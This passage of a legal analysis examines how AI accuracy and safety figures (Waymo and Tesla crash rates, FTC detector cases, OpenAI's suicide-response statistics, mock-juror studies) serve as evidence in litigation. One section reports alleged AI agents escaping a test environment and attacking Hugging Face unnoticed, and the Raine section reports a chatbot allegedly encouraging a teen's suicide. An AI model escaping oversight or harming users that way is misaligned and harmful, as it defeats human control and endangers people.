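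Tesla has since made stronger claims for its newer software. A letter published by Senator Markey's office lists two: that a car using it is "10x safer" than a human-driven one and, based on a revised method, that it has 85 percent fewer crashes. Even a perfectly calculated figure for these cars would be limited as evidence in court, because a person is supposed to supervise the software and the figure can't show how either would do alone.

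### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its crash rate reflects the performance of the software and the remote staff who assist it much more directly. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, reported by Fortune that November, Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

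Waymo calculates its own crash rate from the collisions it must report to the federal regulator, including those in which another driver hit a stationary taxi. The human crash rate is harder to calculate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. They leave out types of vehicle and road that the taxis don't use, and give more weight to neighborhoods where the taxis drive most, because driving downtown is riskier per mile than driving in a quiet suburb. They count a crash between two cars twice because the total mileage includes both cars' miles.

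They also adjust for injuries that nobody reports to the police, which federal researchers have put at about a third of injury crashes. A plaintiff's expert might attack this adjustment because it raises the human crash rate by nearly half, but without it, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

Over 270 million miles, chance also adds little uncertainty to the comparison. If human drivers on these streets have around four such crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo. Random variation in a count of 194 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 84 percent fewer crashes. This interval leaves out any error in the human benchmark, which is probably the larger source of doubt.

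Waymo's comparison avoids most of the faults that Singer found in Tesla's. The company publishes a list of its crashes and explains its method, and its researchers have put earlier versions through peer review. But those researchers work for Waymo and choose the benchmark. For injuries, Waymo's cars are more than five times as safe as the human benchmark, well above the twofold margin that Geistfeld's test requires. Koopman's worry is that risk may shift onto particular groups, and addressing it would require separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and others.

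Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 45 of Waymo's more serious crashes from 2025. In 24, the Waymo car was not moving, and in another seven, someone had hit it from behind. Few of these crashes would give anyone a claim against Waymo, so a crash rate that includes them probably understates how carefully the cars drive.

### Insurance claims

A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re comes closer to measuring legal responsibility because it counted liability claims, which people make when they think the other side should pay. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Swiss Re calculated from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers that people would have had 78 property claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance, so Waymo had 88 percent and 92 percent fewer, respectively.

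The injury result is based on only two claims, both still open at the time. If that count is right, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 72 to 99 percent fewer claims, but still strongly favors Waymo. Robotaxis are also newer than the average car on the road, which could bias most such comparisons, so the study compared Waymo with recent models that have modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

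Claims data can also misrepresent how safe Waymo is. Injured people can take years to claim, which would make Waymo look safer than it is. They may be more likely to claim against a wealthy company than against another driver, which would make Waymo look more dangerous.

### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo's record cannot yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. By autumn 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars, though neither death seems to have been Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit him.

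At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet with two deaths would need to drive about 578 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than that rate, and Waymo has driven less than half that distance. The company could exclude deaths that others caused, but it would then have to exclude them from the human figure too, and it is often unclear from police records who was to blame. The national rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo's cars have hardly driven.

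Serious injuries are more common than deaths and give some indirect evidence about the death rate. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. Cars that seldom injure people seriously probably seldom kill them. But a rare fault, such as failing to recognize an overturned truck, could cause deaths without changing the injury rate much.

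### Simulating an attentive driver

An average crash rate can't show whether a careful person would have avoided a plaintiff's particular crash. To address that question, Waymo's researchers built a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the developing danger. They take the positions and speeds of everyone involved from the car's log or a reconstruction, then simulate the event with the Waymo car replaced by one that the model controls. The other people do what they did in reality. The model brakes or swerves after a delay that depends on how quickly the scene stops matching what a driver would expect. The simulation shows whether the cars still collide and, if so, at what speed.

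A 2022 study compared Waymo's software with a model of a constantly attentive driver in 16 simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each, someone other than the driver being tested had created the danger. The model avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. No real person watches the road as constantly as the model, so it sets a harder standard than the average driver does. That standard is close to the one Koopman and Widen want courts to apply.

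On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If those figures are right, they are a good answer to the charge that the car reacted too slowly. But the simulated driver starts at the speed the Waymo car was going, and a careful person might have slowed down earlier because of the school and the double-parked cars. With the same braking, a car going only slightly slower, at 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. Even the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model would have stopped in time from 10 mph. The federal regulator opened an investigation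 into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, a question the simulation does not address.

Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff's expert could instead simulate the crash with a version of Waymo's software that slows the car near schools, and weigh the injuries that version prevents against the time passengers lose.

### Suits against robotaxi companies

No jury appears to have returned a verdict in an injury suit against the robotaxi companies Waymo, Cruise or Zoox, so no court has had to decide what a record like Waymo's proves. The best-known suits ended in settlements. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors over a collision with one of Cruise's test cars in San Francisco, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care, denied that the car had failed to do so, and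 settled within months. Cruise also settled with a woman whom one of its robotaxis dragged in 2023.

Companies have good reason to settle such cases, because a trial would let the plaintiff's experts examine the software and might produce a ruling that others could use. But settlements leave Waymo without a decision that its statistics are admissible.

The crash rate would barely matter in some suits. In 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo over a crash in San Francisco. She said a passenger getting out of a Waymo taxi had opened a door into her path and that she was thrown into a second Waymo car. Her claim concerns where the taxis stopped and whether their system for warning passengers about cyclists worked. Waymo's average crash rate over millions of miles is very weak evidence on either question.

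### California's freeway ban

Regulators, too, can act on a few incidents even when the average safety record is good. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a section closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year. Its taxis kept running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

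The ban is compatible with the 82 percent figure. Waymo began taking the public onto freeways only in late 2025, so most of its record comes from slower streets and is weak evidence about freeway driving. Every car runs the same software, so a mistake that several of them made at one closure could recur at the next, perhaps with workers on the road. The episode won't count in Waymo's crash rate because there was no collision. But if one of its cars later injures someone in a freeway construction zone, the victim's lawyers could offer the episode as evidence that Waymo knew of the danger, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* used Tesla's earlier crashes.

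## Published accuracy figures as grounds for a claim

Tesla's published crash rates counted against it in *Benavides*, but only because one of its cars had killed someone. Under consumer protection, contract and securities law, a company can face a claim over a published figure itself, sometimes before its product has hurt anyone.

### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, its substantiation rule has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The evidence a company needs depends partly on what experts in the field would consider reasonable and how much harm a false claim could do. If the maker of the scan reader advertised 98 percent accuracy in January but didn't run its first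 trial until June, it would have broken the rule for five months, even if the trial confirmed the number.

Workado, an Arizona company, based its accuracy claim on tests of a different kind of text from what its customers usually submitted. It sold a detector that it said could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 percent figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. On that kind of text, the students' best overall result was 74.5 percent, and the model recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written samples.

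The FTC called this barely better than a coin toss. That comparison is a little unfair, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If both figures come from the same test, and it used equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly classified about 95.8 percent of the human texts. Most of its errors would then have been AI texts it failed to flag. The complaint also raises the risk of students being wrongly accused of cheating, but it does not give the false alarm rate, which is needed to assess that risk.

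The FTC's commissioners approved a final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. The 20-year order requires the company to have evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work (FTC, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim.

IntelliVision, a California company, sold facial recognition software used in home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces, and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares these claims with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In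 December 2023 it also ranked outside the top 100 on one measure, the rate at which a program fails to match two pictures of the same person. The millions of faces were variants of images of about 100,000 people.

No test could have supported "zero bias", because two groups' error rates can always differ by less than the test can detect. The phrase is also ambiguous, since software might wrongly match both groups equally often but fail to recognize one group more often than the other. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a seller who leaves such a term undefined must be able to substantiate every reasonable reading of it. Under that rule, the scan reader's maker could need evidence that the software finds 98 percent of bleeds, as well as evidence of its overall accuracy, because a hospital might reasonably read "98 percent accurate" that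 way.

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sold AI weapons scanners to more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means half of all students without weapons set it off, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning, which would eliminate much of the promised labor savings.

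In December 2024, a federal court in Massachusetts entered an agreed order against Evolv that let some schools cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they already knew how well the scanners worked.

### What testing the orders require

The Evolv order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines acceptable evidence as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A company that ran twenty trials therefore couldn't rely on only the best one.

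The FTC's order requires IntelliVision to record the dates and methods of its tests, any changes to the images, and anything that contradicts the results. The company must also record both the number of images and the number of different people in them, since pictures of the same face are not independent observations.

None of the three orders sets a minimum sample size, a confidence level or an accuracy threshold, so they are much less specific than the federal rule for glucose monitors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

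The FTC, however, lost a case against Innovative Designs, an insulation seller, over the insulating value the company advertised. According to LexBlog, the company had not followed the usual industry test exactly, but the published standard allowed variations. The trial judge held that the FTC had not proved the company's testing inadequate, and an appeals court agreed. An AI company that chose an unusual but defensible test might win in the same way, especially while its kind of product has no settled testing method.

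These orders impose no fines and don't compensate anyone who was injured. A patient cannot sue under the FTC's statute. She also normally couldn't use a settlement to prove that an advertised figure was false, because Evolv and IntelliVision settled without admitting the allegations. State consumer protection laws often let buyers sue, though usually over money they lost. The record-keeping terms may help her more. IntelliVision must keep test results and complaints that call its claims into question for five years after it last makes a claim, and lawyers for someone it injured could request them.

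### A hallucination rate for hospital software

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent, or less than one in 100,000.

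The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In September 2024 the two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about future conduct. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company paid no penalty. It told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate.

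The public accounts do not include Pieces' method for measuring the rate, but a direct test would have been very expensive. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains such an error would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no errors of this kind. If a doctor needed ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The company could use another AI to check the summaries, but it would then have to show that the second AI almost never misses a critical error.

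The required definitions matter because the rate could be a share of summaries or of sentences. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One critical error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. One per 100,000 sentences would mean about 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences.

### When the claim is a name

In its case against Tesla, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected mostly to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars needed a driver, both legally and in practice. After a five-day hearing, an administrative judge found the two names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The DMV accepted the findings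 in December 2025 but gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" before any suspension of its dealer license (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company asked a Los Angeles court in February 2026 to vacate the order. Tesla has good reason to fight the false advertising finding even after dropping the name, because people injured in older cars could cite it when they argue about what an ordinary buyer expected from Autopilot.

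Tesla's customers have had less success than the state. In a federal class action, California buyers say they paid extra for self-driving software that does not work, after Tesla claimed on its website that its cars had all the necessary hardware. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that they could not sue as a class. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read. The court did not decide whether Tesla's claim was false. The buyers have asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

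A customer suing over the advertisement usually has to show that he or she saw it, but a regulator can act without showing that any particular customer did.

### A stated rate as a contract term

In the United States, sales of goods come under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. A seller creates an *express warranty* by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Mere praise or opinion does not create one.

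A number makes a statement look more like a fact. In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine* (1980), which involved a dealer who had bought photocopiers that kept breaking down, a federal appeals court held that the maker's claim that the machines needed a service call every 7,000 to 9,000 copies on average could be a warranty, but that its claim that repairs were very infrequent was too vague. The court added that the dealer had bought machines over many months, so a claim he believed at first might not have been part of the bargain for later purchases, once he had learned it was wrong. A hospital that renews its contract for an AI system after finding that it missed several bleeds could have the same problem.

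Promising a modest accuracy figure protects a seller better than promising perfect detection. Suppose the scan reader's maker promises the hospital that the software will classify at least 98 percent of scans correctly. One misread scan would not breach the contract, which allows for two in every hundred. A single missed bleed would breach the warranty if the maker had promised to detect every bleed, as Evolv allegedly promised to detect every weapon.

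To prove a breach, the hospital needs results from many scans. Suppose it checks 100 and the software got 96 right. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90.2 to 98.4 percent, which includes the promised 98 percent, so the maker will say that the software may be performing as promised. But the hospital only has to show that a breach is more likely than not. A statistician who began with no opinion about the software's accuracy would now see about a 95 percent probability that it is below 98 percent. The maker's own trial of 1,000 scans would be a reason to start with a more favorable opinion, if those scans were similar to the hospital's.

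A program that marks every scan clear could satisfy a 98 percent accuracy warranty if no more than 2 percent of the scans show disease. A careful hospital would therefore ask for a separate warranty on sensitivity, and would specify in the contract who checks the scans and how often.

Under the maker's standard terms, the written contract is often the whole agreement, which can prevent the hospital from relying on a figure in a brochure. Courts also disagree about whether the Code covers software that a customer uses over the internet, although similar principles apply to contracts outside the Code.

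The injured patient was not a party to the contract. Some states extend a seller's warranty to anyone the goods could be expected to injure, while others limit it to the buyer's family, household and guests. If the warranty covers her, she can claim for her injury, but she has to prove that the software fell short of 98 percent overall and that the shortfall probably caused it to miss her bleed. The 2 percent allowance binds her only in that claim. She never agreed to it, so she can still argue in tort that a feasible design change would have caught the bleed.

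The patient may also have a claim for misrepresentation. Under the Second Restatement, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties if another person reasonably relies on the information and puts them in danger. If the maker quoted 98 percent without testing the software on small bleeds, and the hospital stopped checking cleared scans because of that figure, the patient could base her claim on the hospital's reliance, even though she had never heard of the software.

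### Investors

Shareholders can sue when a false safety claim raises a company's share price and the price falls once the truth comes out. They have to show that the statement was false and important, and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Since 1995 federal law has required them to set out specific facts about the company's state of mind before they can demand its documents. The same law protects most predictions if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Shareholders can therefore sue over a false statement that a scan reader is 98 percent accurate, but usually not over a prediction that it should reach 98 percent next year.

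An investor suit, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, failed under these rules in 2024. The investors said that Tesla and Musk had exaggerated how well Autopilot and Full Self-Driving worked and how safe they were. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint because many of the statements were about Tesla's plans for the technology, and the investors had not given enough facts to show that the defendants knew the others were false. In August 2025 shareholders filed another suit, in Texas, after videos showed Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin driving badly and the share price fell.

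An internal test that contradicts the advertised figure would be much stronger evidence, so the Dexcom investors emphasize the company's comparison of its two sensors. Investors can also sue over what a company leaves out, as the *Matrixx* case about the cold remedy Zicam shows.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The newest version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

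In an injury case, the first figure is mainly evidence of notice. A company that counts 1.2 million such users a week can hardly argue that it could not foresee them. The figure also matters when applying Hand's formula, because one change to the model would protect a very large number of people. But it does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. US health officials estimated that 3.8 million adults in the country made a suicide plan in 2022, so any service with 800 million users will have many who are at risk.

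Plaintiffs would be wrong to apply the 9 percent failure rate to the 1.2 million people at risk and claim that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them every week. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and its model probably does better in ordinary ones. The 91 percent pass rate also depends on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, and clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The confidence interval for 1,000 test conversations runs from about 89 to 93 percent, but it does not account for this disagreement.

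The improvement from 77 to 91 percent could help someone harmed by an earlier version, because it suggests a safer design was feasible. In federal court, Rule 407 generally bars evidence of a later safety improvement as proof of negligence or a defect. California courts exclude such evidence in negligence cases but have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product, and how a California court resolves that dispute may therefore affect what evidence the jury hears as well as what the family has to prove.

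### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

Their complaint cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation software could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. It alleges that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. A more accurate detector makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it did not know he was in danger.

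OpenAI could reply that a detector with 99.8 percent accuracy would still raise many false alarms across its whole user base. If it wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the users who were not at risk, it would raise about 1.6 million false alarms a week, more than the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning. That is a good reason not to call the police after every alarm, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing about an account with hundreds of alarms, since repeated alarms from one person are much less likely to be a mistake.

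The parents also say that OpenAI's tests did not resemble actual use. Their complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent on a self-harm test made up of single messages. When OpenAI later tested the model on longer conversations, it scored 73.5 percent. The second test is more relevant because Adam had talked to the model for months. Workado similarly relied on testing that did not resemble actual use.

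OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in its answer to the complaint that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count has the same weakness as a reliability figure, because a hundred good replies don't excuse one that encouraged him. It could still matter to causation and to whether OpenAI's conduct was bad enough for punitive damages.

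Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, over four deaths and three alleged mental health crises. Courts have so far ruled mostly on preliminary questions, such as whether to coordinate the California cases and, in the Character.AI case, whether a chatbot app can be a product. No court appears to have decided what OpenAI's percentages prove.

### California's suit over OpenAI's safety assurances

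California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack. That July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

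The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The assurances it cites contain no percentage, so OpenAI may argue that they are too general to be false. But "constant oversight" is a factual claim that a court can check. It will be hard to defend if, as alleged in the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

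Under the unfair competition law, the state does not have to show that anybody relied on the assurances or was injured. It can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants.

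## What mock jurors do with error rates

Since a trial like *Benavides* cannot show how much a safety figure affected the jury, researchers give made-up cases to people who could serve as jurors. Everyone reads the same short story, called a vignette, except for a detail, such as an AI's error rate, that the researchers vary at random. If verdicts differ between the groups that read different versions by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to that detail.

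### A missed bleed, with and without AI

The most relevant experiment resembles the case of the hospital's scan reader, except that the defendant is a human radiologist. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published it in NEJM AI in 2025 as *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They recruited 1,334 American adults. Roughly half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest read about one who missed a cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

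Each case had five versions. In one, nobody used AI. In two, an AI had also missed the problem, and jurors in one of these learned that 1 percent of the AI's negative results were wrong (its false omission rate). In the last two, the AI had caught the problem and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Jurors in one of these learned that half of the AI's positive results were wrong (its false discovery rate).

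| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when an AI had caught the bleed, but not when they also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. The error rates had less effect in the cancer case. With about 130 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of disclosing the false discovery rate was a drop of 13 to 36 points for the bleed. For the cancer, it ran from a 16-point drop to a 5-point rise, so the error rate may have made no difference there.

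Bernstein told Brown University that people often assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that error rates make them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That explanation fits the 50 percent figure but fits the 1 percent figure less well, because 1 percent makes the AI sound very good. Participants given the 1 percent figure may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see.

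Neither figure should have helped the radiologist as much as it did. If half of the alarms are real, a patient whose scan triggers one has a 50 percent chance of a bleed. At the hypothetical cost of $400,000 per missed bleed, wrongly dismissing such an alarm has an expected loss of $200,000, which justifies a great deal of extra checking. If one patient in 100 has a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would also have a false omission rate of 1 percent, and its failure to flag this bleed would be no evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

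### Why the result may not carry over to the maker

The radiologist was the only defendant in these vignettes. The AI's error rate helped the defense by making the radiologist's decision look more reasonable, either because it discredited the AI that had disagreed or because it suggested that the scan was difficult. An AI maker citing the same error rate would be defending the AI itself.

A 50 percent false discovery rate would probably hurt the maker, because a juror who forgives the radiologist for ignoring a program that raises so many false alarms may well blame the company that sold it. A maker would be more likely to advertise the 1 percent figure, but could not easily use it as the radiologist did. The radiologist could cite the AI's miss as a second opinion, whereas a patient suing the maker would be suing over that miss.

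Jurors may also be less forgiving of companies in general. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

One experiment found that blame placed on an AI does not always shift to the company that deployed it. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where someone had blamed the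 AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

This could substantially reduce a victim's award. Suppose a juror in a $100,000 case puts 60 percent of the fault on the company, 30 percent on the AI and 10 percent on the victim. If the AI's share of the fault all goes to the company, the victim recovers $90,000 in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault. If the company and the victim split that share equally, the victim recovers $75,000. A company might therefore gain by encouraging jurors to see the AI as an independent actor, though the experiment did not test that strategy.

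### Reading twice and following advice

Bernstein's group ran a second experiment on the brain bleed case and published it in Nature Health in March 2026. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, and the radiologist had found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the result and then again afterward. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did when the radiologist read it twice.

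The single-reading result is close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier experiment, which suggests that jurors do penalize doctors for contradicting a correct AI. The second reading reduced that penalty by about as much as the false discovery rate had, even though the doctor missed the bleed both times. Evidence about how carefully the doctor worked may therefore matter to jurors as much as a statistic about the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not study why people judged the two doctors differently. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI had also missed the problem.

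Other researchers have tested whether doctors face less liability when they follow an AI's recommendation. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found in a sample of 2,000 American adults that following the AI's advice and giving standard care each reduced judged liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants, including 1,202 Americans. In the scenario, a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor either accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7.

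When the doctor gave the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor's reasonableness at 5.45 on average if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had not. When the doctor gave a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's recommendation raised the rating by 0.42 points in both cases. A sample of 248 German physicians also rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. Physicians' views matter in Germany because its courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would give less weight to advice from a less accurate system.

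### Why some percentages persuade and others do not

Jurors in the radiology experiment responded strongly to a percentage, but participants in a well-known earlier experiment rarely found a defendant liable on a percentage alone. The psychologist Gary Wells tested versions of the blue bus case in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). In one, the only evidence was that the defendant ran 80 percent of the buses on the road. In another, a witness whose identifications were right 80 percent of the time had identified the defendant's bus. Participants thought the defendant was about 80 percent likely to be responsible in both versions, but fewer than one in ten held the company liable on the traffic figure alone, compared with about two-thirds when there was a witness.

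Wells concluded that people want evidence that depends on what actually happened. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher later used a similar idea, sensitivity, to explain the law.

The two experiments are compatible. In the radiology case, the AI had examined the patient's own scan, as Wells's witness had observed the event in question, so participants could use its error rate to judge how far to trust it. Jurors could use a maker's 98 percent figure the same way if the parties disagreed about whether there was a bleed. Once everybody accepts that the software missed one, its answer is no longer useful evidence about the scan, and the 98 percent describes only other patients. Wells's results suggest that jurors would give such a figure little weight, but they don't prove it, because his participants were deciding whether a statistic was enough to hold a company liable, not whether it was enough to excuse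 one.

### The same crash with and without a human driver

In most experiments that compare the same crash with and without a human driver, people blame the automated car more. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found this in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth people blamed the human driver much more. They attribute both results to what people believe such a car can do. In an experiment with 2,647 people, reported in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found that automated vehicles got more blame when the details of the accident weren't specified. At a trial, a car's log and cameras would supply many of those details, which might reduce the difference.

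Blame also depends on who else could be at fault. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants mostly blamed the manufacturer and the government for crashes of fully automated cars, and put little blame on the person inside. Results for cars that share control with a driver are mixed. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents* describes a study in which people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that when the person and the machine both made a mistake, people blamed the person more. The *Benavides* jury did the same, putting two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

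Judges seem to react much as the public does. At training conferences in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio, researchers gave 531 judges a case in which a taxi, either self-driving or human-driven, hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled the car's sensors or the human driver. The judges put an average of 52 percent of the fault on the self-driving taxi and 43 percent on the human-driven one. In those states, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered something from 67 percent of judges when the taxi was self-driving, compared with 51 percent when a human was driving.

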